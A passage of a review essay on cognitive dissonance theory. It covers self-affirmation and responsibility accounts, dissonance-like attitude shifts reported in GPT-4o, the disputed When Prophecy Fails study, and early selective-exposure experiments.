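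Steele moved further from Festinger with his self-affirmation theory. He proposed that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that an inconsistency is one of many things that can threaten that view. They don't need to resolve the inconsistency if they can restore their self-respect some other way. Steele and Thomas Liu tested this in 1983 with students who had written essays against their own opinions. Before reporting their attitudes, some students answered a questionnaire about economic and political values. Those who cared little about such values changed their attitude to the essay topic. Those who cared deeply about them did not, even though the questionnaire did nothing to resolve the conflict between their essay and their opinion.

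On a strict reading, Festinger's ratio rules out that result, because a value unrelated to the essay is an irrelevant cognition. But the ratio also depends on importance, and thinking about what matters most in life can make an essay about university policy seem trivial. Linda Simon, Jeff Greenberg and Jack Brehm found in 1995 that people who had affirmed a value played down the importance of what they had written, so Festinger's theory can explain the result after all. In 1997 Hart Blanton and his colleagues had students write an essay against funding services for disabled people. Telling the students that they were compassionate increased their attitude change, while praising them for an unrelated quality reduced it. If any boost to self-respect were enough to reduce attitude change, as Steele's account suggests, the praise for compassion should have reduced it too. Aronson's account handles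 this better, because that praise strengthened a self-image that the essay contradicted.

### Responsibility for harm

By the early 1980s, attitude change seemed to require a free choice, a commitment, and a bad result that the person could have foreseen. Cooper and Fazio proposed in 1984 that these conditions, rather than the inconsistency that usually accompanies them, produce the change. On their account, a person who sees that her action has had an unwanted consequence asks who is to blame. If she acted freely and could have foreseen the consequence, she holds herself responsible and feels bad. Changing her attitude makes the consequence less unwelcome. For example, a student who persuades someone that a dull task is fun can come to believe that it really is fun, which would mean she has done no harm.

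Cooper and Stephen Worchel had repeated the boring-task experiment in 1970 and found the effect of a small payment only when the listener seemed to believe the lie. In a sharper test in 1989, Steven Scher and Cooper asked students to write for or against a new student fee, and told some of them that their essays were likely to backfire, so that an essay against the fee would help to bring it in. Students who argued for what they already believed moved towards accepting the fee when they had been told their essays were likely to backfire. Students whose essays would do no harm did not, even when they had argued against their own beliefs.

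In 1996, Harmon-Jones, Brehm and three colleagues responded with an experiment designed to remove the consequences. Students tasted a fruit drink spoiled with vinegar, wrote a sentence saying that they liked it, and threw the paper away, so the sentence could not mislead anyone. Students who had been given a choice about what to write still rated the drink more favourably than students who had been told what to write.

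Each side can explain the other's best experiment. Cooper can treat writing a falsehood as an unwanted consequence even if nobody reads it, but then almost any inconsistency counts as a consequence and the two theories become hard to tell apart. Festinger's defenders can reply that "I oppose the fee" conflicts with "I have helped to bring it in", whichever side the writer took in the essay. The result from 39 laboratories is a bigger problem for Cooper and Fazio than for Festinger, because their definition of responsibility includes freedom of choice. It also counts against the vinegar experiment, which relies on a difference between high and low choice.

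### Why inconsistency might matter

Festinger compared dissonance with hunger but did not explain what purpose dissonance serves. A preference for consistency is not as obviously useful as hunger, which keeps people alive. Harmon-Jones's action-based account, which he first set out in 1999 and later developed with Cindy Harmon-Jones, holds that cognitions carry tendencies to act, and that a person acts hesitantly and badly when these tendencies conflict. Under this account, the discomfort signals the conflict, and liking the chosen option more helps the person act on the choice.

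If so, people who are already thinking about how to carry out a decision should change their attitudes more. In 2002 the Harmon-Joneses had people make an easy or a difficult choice, then write about either the steps needed to carry out an important decision or something neutral. After a difficult choice, the ratings of the two options spread further apart among those who had written about steps than among those who had written about something neutral. Chen and Risen's statistical objection is weaker here because it applies to both groups, so it would not explain the difference between them.

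Cooper objects that people who are forced into an inconsistency must also act, yet seem to feel no need to become consistent. This was a good objection while the choice effect looked secure, but it is much weaker now. Another problem is that Festinger and Carlsmith's students had nothing left to do after they had told the lie and taken the money, so it is unclear what action liking the pegs would have helped them carry out. The Harmon-Joneses can reply that the tendency is general and operates even when it is of no use, much as people enjoy sugar they don't need. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to test on past actions, which most dissonance experiments involve.

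### The same pattern in a language model

In 2025 the argument about motives extended to language models. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In 900 conversations, the model wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical topic, and then answered four questions about him with an instruction to disregard the essay. Half the prompts said the model could freely choose which side to take, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful. The other half told it which essay to write. The ratings moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the model was given an apparent choice. Compared with the statistical essay, praising Putin had an effect of d = 2.75 with choice and 2.01 without, and criticising him had an effect of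 1.83 with choice and 1.37 without. One model answering the same question 150 times probably varies less than 150 people would, which inflates d. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the rating of Putin's leadership was 1.5 points higher after a freely chosen favourable essay than after an unfavourable one.

Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of human selfhood, because every major account of consistency ties the importance of choice to a self that chooses. They added that their results do not suggest consciousness or free will. Cummins, Elson and Hussey replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025) that a model's output always depends on its context window, the text it is processing at the time, and that favourable text tends to produce more of it. They repeated the first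 of the two Putin studies, which had not varied choice, and found that ratings followed the essay even when the user had supplied it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the charge of treating the model as human in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), saying that they had written of mimicry. They also offered new data that they say invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence.

The experiment with supplied essays shows that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have written anything, but it doesn't address the choice effect. For that, Cummins and colleagues argue that small changes of wording, such as an offer of choice, can alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to a self. This is a reason for caution, but it hardly explains why the change should go in the direction that psychologists expect. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against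 LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss models as "just" predictors of text must also explain what exactly models lack. A simple possibility is that GPT-4o learned the pattern from descriptions of it, because psychologists have been writing for decades that free choice increases attitude change. That would fit with the model showing the effect when students in 39 laboratories did not.

In a later study of a related question, *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas along with an answer that the model had not favoured, and varied whose answer they said it was. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91% of the time when the prompt described it as the model's own, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. In the newer GPT-5.4, the rates for answers attributed to itself and to another AI differed by only 5 percentage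 points. The study did not use essays or vary choice, so it does not replicate the Putin study, but it suggests that such effects may be specific to particular models.

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used a small language model to build three kinds of artificial participant, each of which worked through a different series of questions before acting. The questions based on Festinger's theory had the participant look for any contradiction and choose a way to resolve it. Those based on Aronson's had it look only for threats to its moral or competent self. Those based on Bem's had it consider what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what such a person would do. All three rated the boring task higher after a payment of $5 than after $200: 0.92 against 0.09 for Festinger's version, 0.77 against 0.39 for Aronson's,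 and 0.94 against −0.02 for Bem's. The team adjusted the simulations by hand until they reproduced the known effects, and had to insert a memory of finding the task tedious because the participants kept treating it as a mindfulness exercise. The results therefore don't show which process people use, but they do show that a procedure with no step for discomfort can produce the behaviour that made dissonance famous.

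We also can't infer a self from GPT-4o's ratings alone. If several processes would produce the same pattern, finding it isn't enough to establish which one is at work, in a person or in a machine. Zanna and Cooper took a better approach by changing how people could explain their tension, keeping the essay the same, and checking whether the attitude change went away.

### What each account implies about reading

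Of the six theorists and teams, only Festinger made the choice of information a central prediction. The others built their accounts around attitude change, but it is fairly easy to work out what those accounts imply about what people choose to read. Suppose the woman who bought the hatchback can now read either praise or criticism of it.

| Account | When she should favour praise | What should weaken the preference |
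|---|---|---|
| Festinger: inconsistency | She knows things that clash with the purchase | Resolving the clash, for example by deciding that the car is quiet |
| Bem: self-perception | She infers from the purchase that she likes the car, and so finds praise more believable or interesting | An obvious outside reason for buying, such as a huge discount |
| Aronson: self-consistency | She thinks of herself as a shrewd buyer | A low opinion of her own judgement |
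| Steele: self-affirmation | Her self-respect is shaken and she has no other way to restore it | Thinking about something unrelated that she values |
| Cooper and Fazio: responsibility | She chose freely and could have foreseen the car's faults | Evidence that the faults were unforeseeable or someone else's doing |
| Harmon-Jones: action | She still has to act on the decision | Having nothing left to do |

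Bem's account gives the owner no reason to avoid criticism of her car, though she may be less interested in it. It also implies that blaming a pill for her unease should make no difference to what she reads. On Cooper and Fazio's account, she might eagerly read a report that the factory hid a defect, because it suggests that the problem was not her fault. On Festinger's account, she should usually avoid such a report because it reflects badly on the car. If the Harmon-Joneses are right, she should welcome criticism that helps her use the car, such as a warning about how to treat the gearbox.

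Most experiments on selective exposure don't separate these possibilities. Typically, people freely make a choice that matters to them and then pick from articles for and against it, with no chance to affirm another value or blame someone else. Every account in the table allows for some preference for supportive articles under those conditions, so finding one would not show that inconsistency caused it.

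## Did believers cling to their prophecy after it failed?

Festinger's most famous evidence came from outside the laboratory. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which he wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group near Chicago who expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954. It reports that when the flood didn't come, the most committed members kept believing and began to look for converts. A November 2025 study of Festinger's own papers disputed nearly all of this.

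### The flood that was called off

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She believed they had warned her of the flood and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead lost his job shortly before the flood was due, after trying to convert student patients. The three psychologists read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

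They expected belief to survive a failed prediction under five conditions:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how she behaves.
2. She has committed herself by doing something important that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Those events happen, and she recognises that they have.
5. Other believers support her.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, and the next two make its failure hard to deny. The remaining way to reduce dissonance is to add consonant cognitions, or thoughts that fit the belief, and every convert supplies one. The authors therefore predicted that recruiting would increase after the failure, though one might expect the group to keep quiet. They thought that an isolated believer would probably give up the belief.

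On the evening of 20 December, Martin's followers, who had rehearsed a password ("I left my hat at home"), removed all the metal from their clothes and waited for a visitor at midnight. Nobody came. Shortly before five in the morning, Martin wrote down a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and hoped again for a saucer. This change in how the group treated the press is the main evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* for increased recruiting. Martin soon left the Chicago area under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and the group scattered. *When Prophecy Fails* suggests that the movement might have grown if it had been more effective.

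### Recruiting before the failure

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar and not the philosopher of the same name, compared the book with newly unsealed notes in Festinger's papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months. In April 1954, Martin wrote down messages in which aliens told her to spread the news. In August, Charles Laughead sent a letter to more than fifty people. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, although according to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of the recipients published it. Martin also complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students.

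Some of Kelly's other evidence is weaker. He cites Riecken's note of 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". But the group had waited in vain for a flying saucer the day before, and *When Prophecy Fails* counts such disappointments as failures too. Kelly objects that this makes it possible to fit the timeline to the data, and he has a good example. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half doing the same for an Air Force sergeant. The book uses only the sergeant's visit to illustrate the group's technique for winning converts.

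The group could have recruited before the predicted date and still recruited more afterwards, but Marsh Ray, an observer who visited on Christmas Day, saw no recruiting and described people waiting for a sign. A simpler explanation for the calls to newspapers is that members wanted to give their own version of events after reporters had mocked them for days. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, had already pointed out that the group also sought press attention before the date.

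### Brother Henry

The observers also influenced the group they had come to watch. They made up about a third of it, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself by describing an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams later faked messages from aliens for another member. She was helping look after the Laugheads' children when a psychologist came to check on their welfare, and she told the psychologist to stop and consult her boss. The psychologist's superiors then had her drop the case.

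Riecken was the most influential observer. Martin called him Brother Henry, told him he was God's favourite son and asked him for messages. In the early hours of 21 December, Riecken made a sarcastic remark about one of her attempts to explain the failure, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he himself had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically", Festinger noted, and began to write the message that God had spared the world.

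Laughead's speech vividly described what commitment does to a belief, but he gave it to a man whom the group revered and who had just asked him for reassurance. It therefore isn't good evidence of what he would have said or thought if left alone.

### Did the authors know?

Kelly goes further and concludes that the authors knew their central claims were false. In *When Criticism Fails* (2026), Baggio and Amouroux, a social psychologist and a historian of psychology, accept that the book may distort what happened, but they deny that the notes prove intent, because researchers attached to a theory can read ambiguous events as support for it without lying. They quote several occasions on which Riecken avoided acting as a prophet. He told one boy that he did not receive writings as Martin did, and told a woman who asked about the flood that explaining it was not his job. They suggest that his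 sarcasm was a lapse at four in the morning, when he was tired and irritable. They also found nothing to support Kelly's statement that Riecken rejected Martin's earlier message as inadequate.

Baggio and Amouroux make the stronger case about that night, but they do not discuss what Riecken did when the study was ending. According to Kelly, Riecken then told the members that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare their accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew, and used this role to interview them. He also put a "Seal of Protection" on a box of Martin's prophecies and gave it to Don Salzman, another observer. In the book, a believer called Mark has the box and won't break the seal even to retrieve his own documents. Riecken and his coauthors present this as a sign of lasting faith, but unless the box later changed hands, they had reason to know that the story was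 wrong. This is the most damaging detail in Kelly's article, although one false anecdote doesn't show that they disbelieved their main conclusion.

Festinger's two accounts of the group also differ. In 1956, he and his co-authors wrote that 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, that only eight of them were heavily committed, and that several people left as the saucers failed to arrive. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely in the messages and whose conviction did not seem to waver, "at least on the surface". Part of the difference may come from whom he counted as a member, but the later version is much tidier, and he used that version to support the general theory.

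The researchers' influence matters more to the theory than their honesty. Whether Riecken acted deliberately or made a mistake, Martin wrote the crucial message just after he came back with his faith restored, and nobody can know what she would have written if he hadn't.

### Giving up a prophecy or reinterpreting it

Kelly argues that Martin soon recanted. In 1955 she told the editor of *The Saucerian*, a UFO magazine, that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, but she didn't defend the 1954 prediction or the message that replaced it in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found no formal recantation by the Laugheads, but also no sign that they tried to spread the prophecy afterwards.

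"Recanted" may be too strong. Saying that she had never really expected a saucer is different from admitting that she was wrong, and it conveniently removes an inconsistency. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Melton calls this spiritualisation, in which believers decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. He considers it the usual way religious groups rescue a failed prophecy.

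The historian Aaron Gulyas made a related objection to The Debrief, saying that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that *When Prophecy Fails* itself uses a narrower test. It treats the failure of the Millerites' prediction that Christ would return in 1844 as refuting their sect, not as a reason to give up Christianity. By that standard, only continued belief in Martin's flood and its cancellation should count. This reply is fair as a criticism of the book but less convincing as an argument against dissonance theory, since people can reduce dissonance by dropping a date to save a larger belief. A sensible believer in flying saucers might also do this without feeling any dissonance, because one failed prediction does not show that saucers don't exist.

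The group's break-up is also ambiguous evidence. Its leader had fled, and Charles Laughead was facing proceedings over his sanity, so members could have stopped meeting while still believing.

### Other groups, other dates

Other failed prophecies might settle the question if Martin's group can't. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the study. They observed about 135 Pentecostals who went into fallout shelters on 4 July to await a nuclear war and came out 42 days later. Kelly reports neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, but in Melton's account of the same study, the followers shouted that they had had victory when their leader asked them. They then reread her prophecies, decided that she had never predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. They made no greater effort to win converts.

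The table combines Melton's and Kelly's accounts of this and other cases.

| Group | Belief after the failure | Recruiting after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals in shelters (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) | Reaffirmed, with the prophecy reinterpreted | No increase |
| A Baha'i group expecting an apocalypse (Balch and colleagues, 1983) | Weaker, in a smaller group | Not reported in either account |
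| Jehovah's Witnesses, several dates (Zygmunt, 1970; Singelenberg, 1989) | The movement survived | Decreased |
| Universal Link, a network expecting a revelation by Christmas 1967 | Reinterpreted as a spiritual event | No noticeable increase |
| Millerites, 1844 | Many left, and others reinterpreted the date | One local group went out to comfort fellow believers, not to convert the public |

None of these cases shows the rise in recruiting that Festinger and his co-authors predicted. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complains that scholars have made this the only test of *When Prophecy Fails*. He has a point, because the general theory allows for other ways to reduce dissonance. But recruiting was the surprising part of the prediction, since many theories would predict that some people will explain away a disappointment.

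Scholars of religion have been more sympathetic to the idea that belief survives. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson cautioned against relying on Martin's group and thought the authors had overemphasised recruiting, but he agreed with them that many groups outlive a failed prophecy. In a separate article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that this conclusion rests on survivorship bias, the error of generalising from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose that 100 groups predict the end of the world and 80 of them dissolve soon after the date. If scholars later find one in twenty of the dissolved groups and half of the survivors, they will study 4 failures and 10 survivals, and conclude that about 71% of groups survive when the true figure is 20%.

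Even among the published cases, Kelly finds that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Of the five survivals he counts in Melton's article, two groups fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. He also reports that both Melton and Dawson counted Martin's group as a survivor. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) adds the Ghost Dance among the Cherokee, who abandoned it after a predicted hailstorm failed to destroy the earth. Kelly suggests that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations, as Martin's group did. When a prophecy based on scripture fails, believers can decide that the interpreter was wrong and the scripture is still true.

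A group's survival is also poor evidence about its individual members. If the doubters leave and the keenest believers stay, the group's average conviction rises even though nobody has become more convinced.

### How much the case can bear

The 1954 study is very weak evidence for dissonance theory. It covers one small group that included undercover researchers, and the book's account of recruiting before and after the failure is unreliable. The book's most useful finding is that members who had been less committed, or who had less support from other believers, were more likely to lose faith, as the five conditions imply. But the researchers did not decide who faced the failure alone, and those who gathered at Martin's house were probably the keenest to begin with.

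The collapse of the group does not refute the theory either. Festinger could explain the followers who went home on 21 December as easily as those who stayed, by saying that the beliefs of those who left were less resistant to change. The other cases do count against the narrower claim that believers respond to a failed prophecy by looking for converts. The experiments on attitude change and choice of information do not depend on what Martin's followers did, so they have to be judged on their own results.

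## Did early experiments find that people avoid opposing information after a choice?

Between 1957 and 1967, psychologists ran more than a dozen experiments on what people read or listen to after taking a position. The results were so mixed that two leading researchers recommended abandoning the research.

Festinger predicted that people would both seek supporting information and avoid opposing information. Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2011), in *A Turn Toward Avoidance?*, argue that these predictions need separate tests. Supporting information only comforts, while opposing information hurts at first but can be satisfying to refute, which weakens the reason to avoid it. One problem with the early experiments was that most measured only how much people preferred supporting to opposing information. If a car buyer picks praise of her car over criticism, she may like the praise, dislike the criticism,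 or both. Few experimenters also offered neutral information, which they needed to distinguish these possibilities.

### Card players and car buyers

Festinger described his own experiment in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*. Each player picked one of two sides in a card game and bet money against the experimenter. He could later pay to change sides. After a dozen hands, the experimenter handed him a graph that supposedly showed the true odds for his side, and timed how long he looked at it. By Festinger's theory, a player who was losing moderately should have avoided the graph, because it would probably show that he had picked the wrong side. A player who was losing heavily should have wanted to see it, because he was close to switching. The times roughly followed this pattern. *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis* (Soley, 1981) reports that Arthur Cohen, Jack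 Brehm and Bibb Latané repeated the experiment in 1959 and found the same pattern.

A strength of this design is that participants were offered only the graph, so a short look suggests reluctance to see it rather than a preference for something else. But heavy losers who could still change sides had an obvious practical reason to check the odds, whether or not they felt any dissonance. Only the moderate losers' short looks are hard to explain by this practical motive.

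Also in 1957, Danuta Ehrlich and three colleagues interviewed 125 men in Minneapolis, about half of whom had just bought a new car. The interviewers showed each man copies of newspapers and magazines he read and asked which car advertisements he had noticed and which he had read. New owners read more of the advertisements for their own car than of those for other cars. Owners of older cars showed this pattern much less.

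Ehrlich's team also asked which other cars each man had considered. New owners read advertisements for those cars at least as often as advertisements for cars they had never thought of buying, even though advertisements praising a car they had rejected should have been the most unpleasant to read. The study therefore offers some evidence that people seek supporting information after a choice, but no evidence that they avoid opposing information.

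Even the evidence that owners sought supporting information is weak. Advertisements contain only praise, so owners had no chance to read criticism of their own cars, and an owner who was simply curious about his car would have behaved the same way as one who needed reassurance. Owners might also have found it easier to remember reading about a car they now drove every day.

### Essays or multiple choice

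In 1959 Judson Mills, Elliot Aronson and Hal Robinson tested praise and criticism separately. They let students choose between an essay exam and an objective one, such as multiple choice, and then asked them to rank six fictitious articles based on their titles. Students who saw favourable titles preferred articles that praised the exam they had chosen. Contrary to dissonance theory, those who saw unfavourable titles ranked criticism of the exam they had rejected no higher than criticism of their own. The importance of the choice made no difference.

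A student might just be more interested in the exam he is going to take. Let *t* be the extra interest an article gets from being about that exam, and *s* the extra interest it gets from supporting his choice.

| Titles | Article about the chosen exam | Article about the rejected exam | Preference for the supporting article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Supports the choice: *s* + *t* | Opposes it: 0 | *s* + *t* |
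| Unfavourable | Opposes the choice: *t* | Supports it: *s* | *s* − *t* |

If the preference is zero for unfavourable titles, *s* and *t* are equal, and only half of the preference for favourable titles comes from a wish for support. This calculation is rough and relies on a null result, but it shows why the car advertisements, which all belong in the first row, probably exaggerate the effect. Lance Canon suggested another explanation, that people find criticism less useful than praise and so take little interest in any of it.

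Sidney Rosen repeated the experiment in 1961 and again found that importance had no effect. His students preferred agreeing articles overall. But he also included articles that advised people to switch from one exam to the other, and among these the students preferred the ones that advised against their own choice. Reviewers have often cited this as a direct contradiction of Festinger. The students may again just have been curious about themselves, since a student who has picked the essay exam learns little from an article telling other people to pick it too.

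Rankings also can't show whether people are seeking information or avoiding it, as Ramon Rhine pointed out in 1967. His example came from Norman Feather, who had asked smokers and non-smokers in 1962 to rank article titles by interest. Smokers gave "Smoking Does Not Lead to Lung Cancer" an average rank of 3.44, while non-smokers gave it 8.72 (a lower number means more interest). The difference could mean that smokers wanted to read the article or that non-smokers avoided it. A title can also drop in a ranking just because another title moves up.

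In Feather's experiments, smokers were more interested than non-smokers in articles about smoking and cancer, whether the articles argued for or against a link. In a second test, reported in *Cognitive dissonance, sensitivity, and evaluation* (1963), Feather found that smokers did not seek out evidence against the link, and did not reject information about harm more than non-smokers did. This fits poorly with Festinger's example of the smoker who reads only reassuring information. Soley objects that smoking is a habit, not an opinion, and that many smokers may accept that it causes cancer. That is true, but Festinger's smoker was supposed to feel dissonance precisely because she knew smoking causes cancer.

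### Mothers and wiretaps

Other experiments challenged an opinion that people already held. Angerstein (1967), in *Dissonance in Relation to Discrepant Information and Anxiety*, describes one that J. Stacy Adams published in 1961. Most of the 100 mothers in the study believed that children's behaviour is mainly learned. Some heard a recorded talk that stressed heredity, and others heard one that stressed upbringing. Adams then asked whether they would like to attend either of two lectures, one for each view, several weeks later. Mothers who had heard the talk on heredity were more likely than the others to want a lecture that agreed with their original opinion, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, reports that overall, mothers overwhelmingly chose the lecture that supported their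 view.

Adams varied the challenge at random, which lets us rule out differences between the two groups of mothers. But the talks also changed what was new to them. A mother who had just heard a talk on upbringing might not want another, while one who had just heard about heredity might want to hear the other side. These wishes would produce the difference Adams found. The general preference for the lecture on upbringing may also have a practical explanation, since that lecture might tell a mother what to do with her child and a lecture on heredity probably wouldn't. And because mothers chose between lectures, their answers don't measure avoidance separately.

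May Brodbeck had tried something similar in 1956 with 160 student volunteers and the subject of wiretapping. In groups of 12 to 15, they listened to speeches against their own view, restated their position publicly, and chose which side to hear next. Brodbeck reported that more of them chose their own side than would be expected by chance. In 1962 Ivan Steiner recalculated her figures and concluded that students whose confidence the speeches had shaken leaned towards the opposing side. Soley did the same for students who had stayed confident and found that they preferred the opposing side by a wide margin, so Brodbeck's figures are weak evidence for either conclusion.

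### When the other side is useful

Canon's experiment appeared in Festinger's 1964 book. Students read four case studies and answered one question about each. To raise or lower their confidence, Canon told some that their answers had been right and others that theirs had been wrong. He then told them they would have to defend their last answer, either in a debate or in a short written paragraph, and offered them articles for and against it. Confident students preparing for a debate preferred articles that opposed their answer. Unconfident students preparing to write a paragraph preferred articles that supported it. The other two groups slightly preferred supporting articles.

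Debaters read opposing arguments because they need to know what their opponents will say. Canon's result shows that usefulness can outweigh any wish for agreement. It also creates a problem for the other experiments, because when supporting information is more useful, people will prefer it even without dissonance. The students writing a paragraph in their own defence, for instance, had a practical reason to read the articles that agreed with them.

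In a partial replication in 1965, Jonathan Freedman found the effect of usefulness again, but not the effect of confidence. In another experiment that year, he had students listen to an interview with a candidate and judge how good the candidate was. They could then read someone else's evaluation, and nearly all of them chose one that disagreed with their own. They had little at stake, and they could surely expect to learn more from an evaluation that contradicted their own than from one that repeated it.

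In 1964 Judson Mills and Abraham Ross told some students that 80% of people agreed with their decision on a neutral subject, and told others that 80% disagreed. Among students whose answers would stay private, those told that most people agreed were more interested in supporting information, though one would expect the others to want more reassurance. Canon's confident students, by contrast, had been more willing to read the other side. It is hard to explain both effects of confidence with the same theory.

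Festinger's 1964 book also included an experiment by Jon Jecker that bears on his claim that people read impartially before a decision and with bias after it. Jecker timed how long students read about possible partners, which is a better measure than ranking titles because it records actual reading. Some students had yet to choose a partner, some had chosen, and others knew they would not be choosing. Those who had chosen showed no reliable preference for information that favoured their choice. Soley recalculated the times and found that, after an initial look at everything, these students spent longer on information that went against their choice.

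### Pressing a button to hear

Another weakness of rankings is that they require no effort or commitment. In 1965, Timothy Brock found that people who ranked titles did not believe they would have to read the articles unless the articles were actually there. Two years later, he and Joe Balloun published a cleverer measure. They played recorded speeches through static and gave each listener a button that cleared the static for a few seconds, so anyone who wanted to hear the speech properly had to keep pressing it.

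Smokers pressed more often than non-smokers during a speech that disputed the link between smoking and cancer, and non-smokers pressed more often than smokers during one that affirmed it. The more religious students were, the less they pressed during an attack on Christianity. This is some of the best early evidence for Festinger's prediction, because pressing takes effort and listeners didn't know that their presses measured their openness. Novelty doesn't easily explain the results. If smokers pressed for the defence of smoking because they had seldom heard it, non-smokers should have done the same, but they preferred the more familiar warning.

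Each speech also played by itself, so listeners did not have to give up one message to hear another. Even so, someone who didn't press the button may have been avoiding the message or may not have cared about it. A devout student could let the static cover an attack on Christianity because it upset him or because he thought it was silly. As in Feather's experiments, nobody assigned people to smoke or to pray, so the groups may have differed in many other ways.

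During the 1964 American presidential campaign, Aaron Lowin sent supporters of Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater sample arguments and invited them to order political brochures by post. They tended to order brochures with strong arguments for their own candidate or weak arguments for the other. Weak opposing arguments are easy to refute, so voters might find them more reassuring than threatening. This result can fit dissonance theory, but only if we drop the simple rule that people avoid all opposing information.

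### Fourteen studies and three successes

In 1965 Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 laboratory studies, including several of those above. Soley reports that they counted only three in favour of the predicted preference, while the other eleven showed no preference, ambiguous results or a preference for the opposing side. According to Hart and colleagues, the review found that experiments in which people chose freely contradicted the prediction as often as they confirmed it. The two descriptions are compatible if only a few of the eleven showed a clear preference for the opposing side. Freedman and Sears concluded that the laboratory evidence did not support a general preference for agreement, and advised researchers to study other influences on what people choose.

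Freedman and Sears counted successes, which understates the support that small experiments give a theory. Suppose people have a modest preference for information they agree with, with a *d* of 0.36, the size Hart and colleagues estimated in 2009 after pooling many more studies. An experiment comparing two groups of 20 would then get a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Three successes out of fourteen is about the same rate, so Freedman and Sears would have seen much the same record even if Festinger had been right about the average person.

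Small samples can't explain all of these results, though. If the true effect were 0.36, an experiment of this size would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving a significant result in the wrong direction. The results for Canon's debaters and Freedman's interview judges need another explanation, and an obvious one is that the opposing information was useful to them.

Soley has a different complaint, that the reviewers combined two kinds of experiment. Some tested whether people favour information that fits a decision they have just made in the laboratory, and others tested whether people favour information that fits opinions they already held. Soley found almost no support for the first preference and rather more for the second, though much of that support came from studies that Freedman and Sears had not included or that appeared later. If he is right, the preference looks less like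 a response to dissonance, because it appears with old opinions but not with new decisions. He explained it by suggesting that people more readily notice what is familiar and important to them.

### Why audiences hear what they already believe

Freedman and Sears did not deny that audiences are biased. In a study of the 1940 presidential election in Ohio, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that about two-thirds of the firmest partisans had seen or heard more of their own side's campaign than of the other's. Wilbur Schramm and Richard Carter found that Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have watched a long television broadcast by a Republican candidate in California in 1958. Many people took results like these as proof that audiences prefer messages they agree with.

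Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, pointed out that "selective exposure" could mean several things, including only that an audience is unusual in some way or that its members agree with the speaker more than other people do. Neither implies that anyone chose the message because they agreed with it. Sears and Freedman called bias that arises from people's circumstances instead of their preferences "de facto selectivity."

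Another of the field studies concerned a publicity campaign for the United Nations in Cincinnati. Suppose educated people were more likely both to support the UN and to notice any campaign about world affairs. Supporters would then notice the campaign more often than opponents overall, even if supporters and opponents with the same education noticed it equally often.

| Group (100 people each) | UN supporters | Supporters who notice the campaign | Opponents who notice it |
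|---|---|---|---|
| More educated | 70 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Less educated | 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Everyone | 110 | 50 of 110 (45%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Nobody in the example considers whether the campaign agrees with them, but anyone who looked only at the last row would think that supporters sought it out and opponents avoided it.

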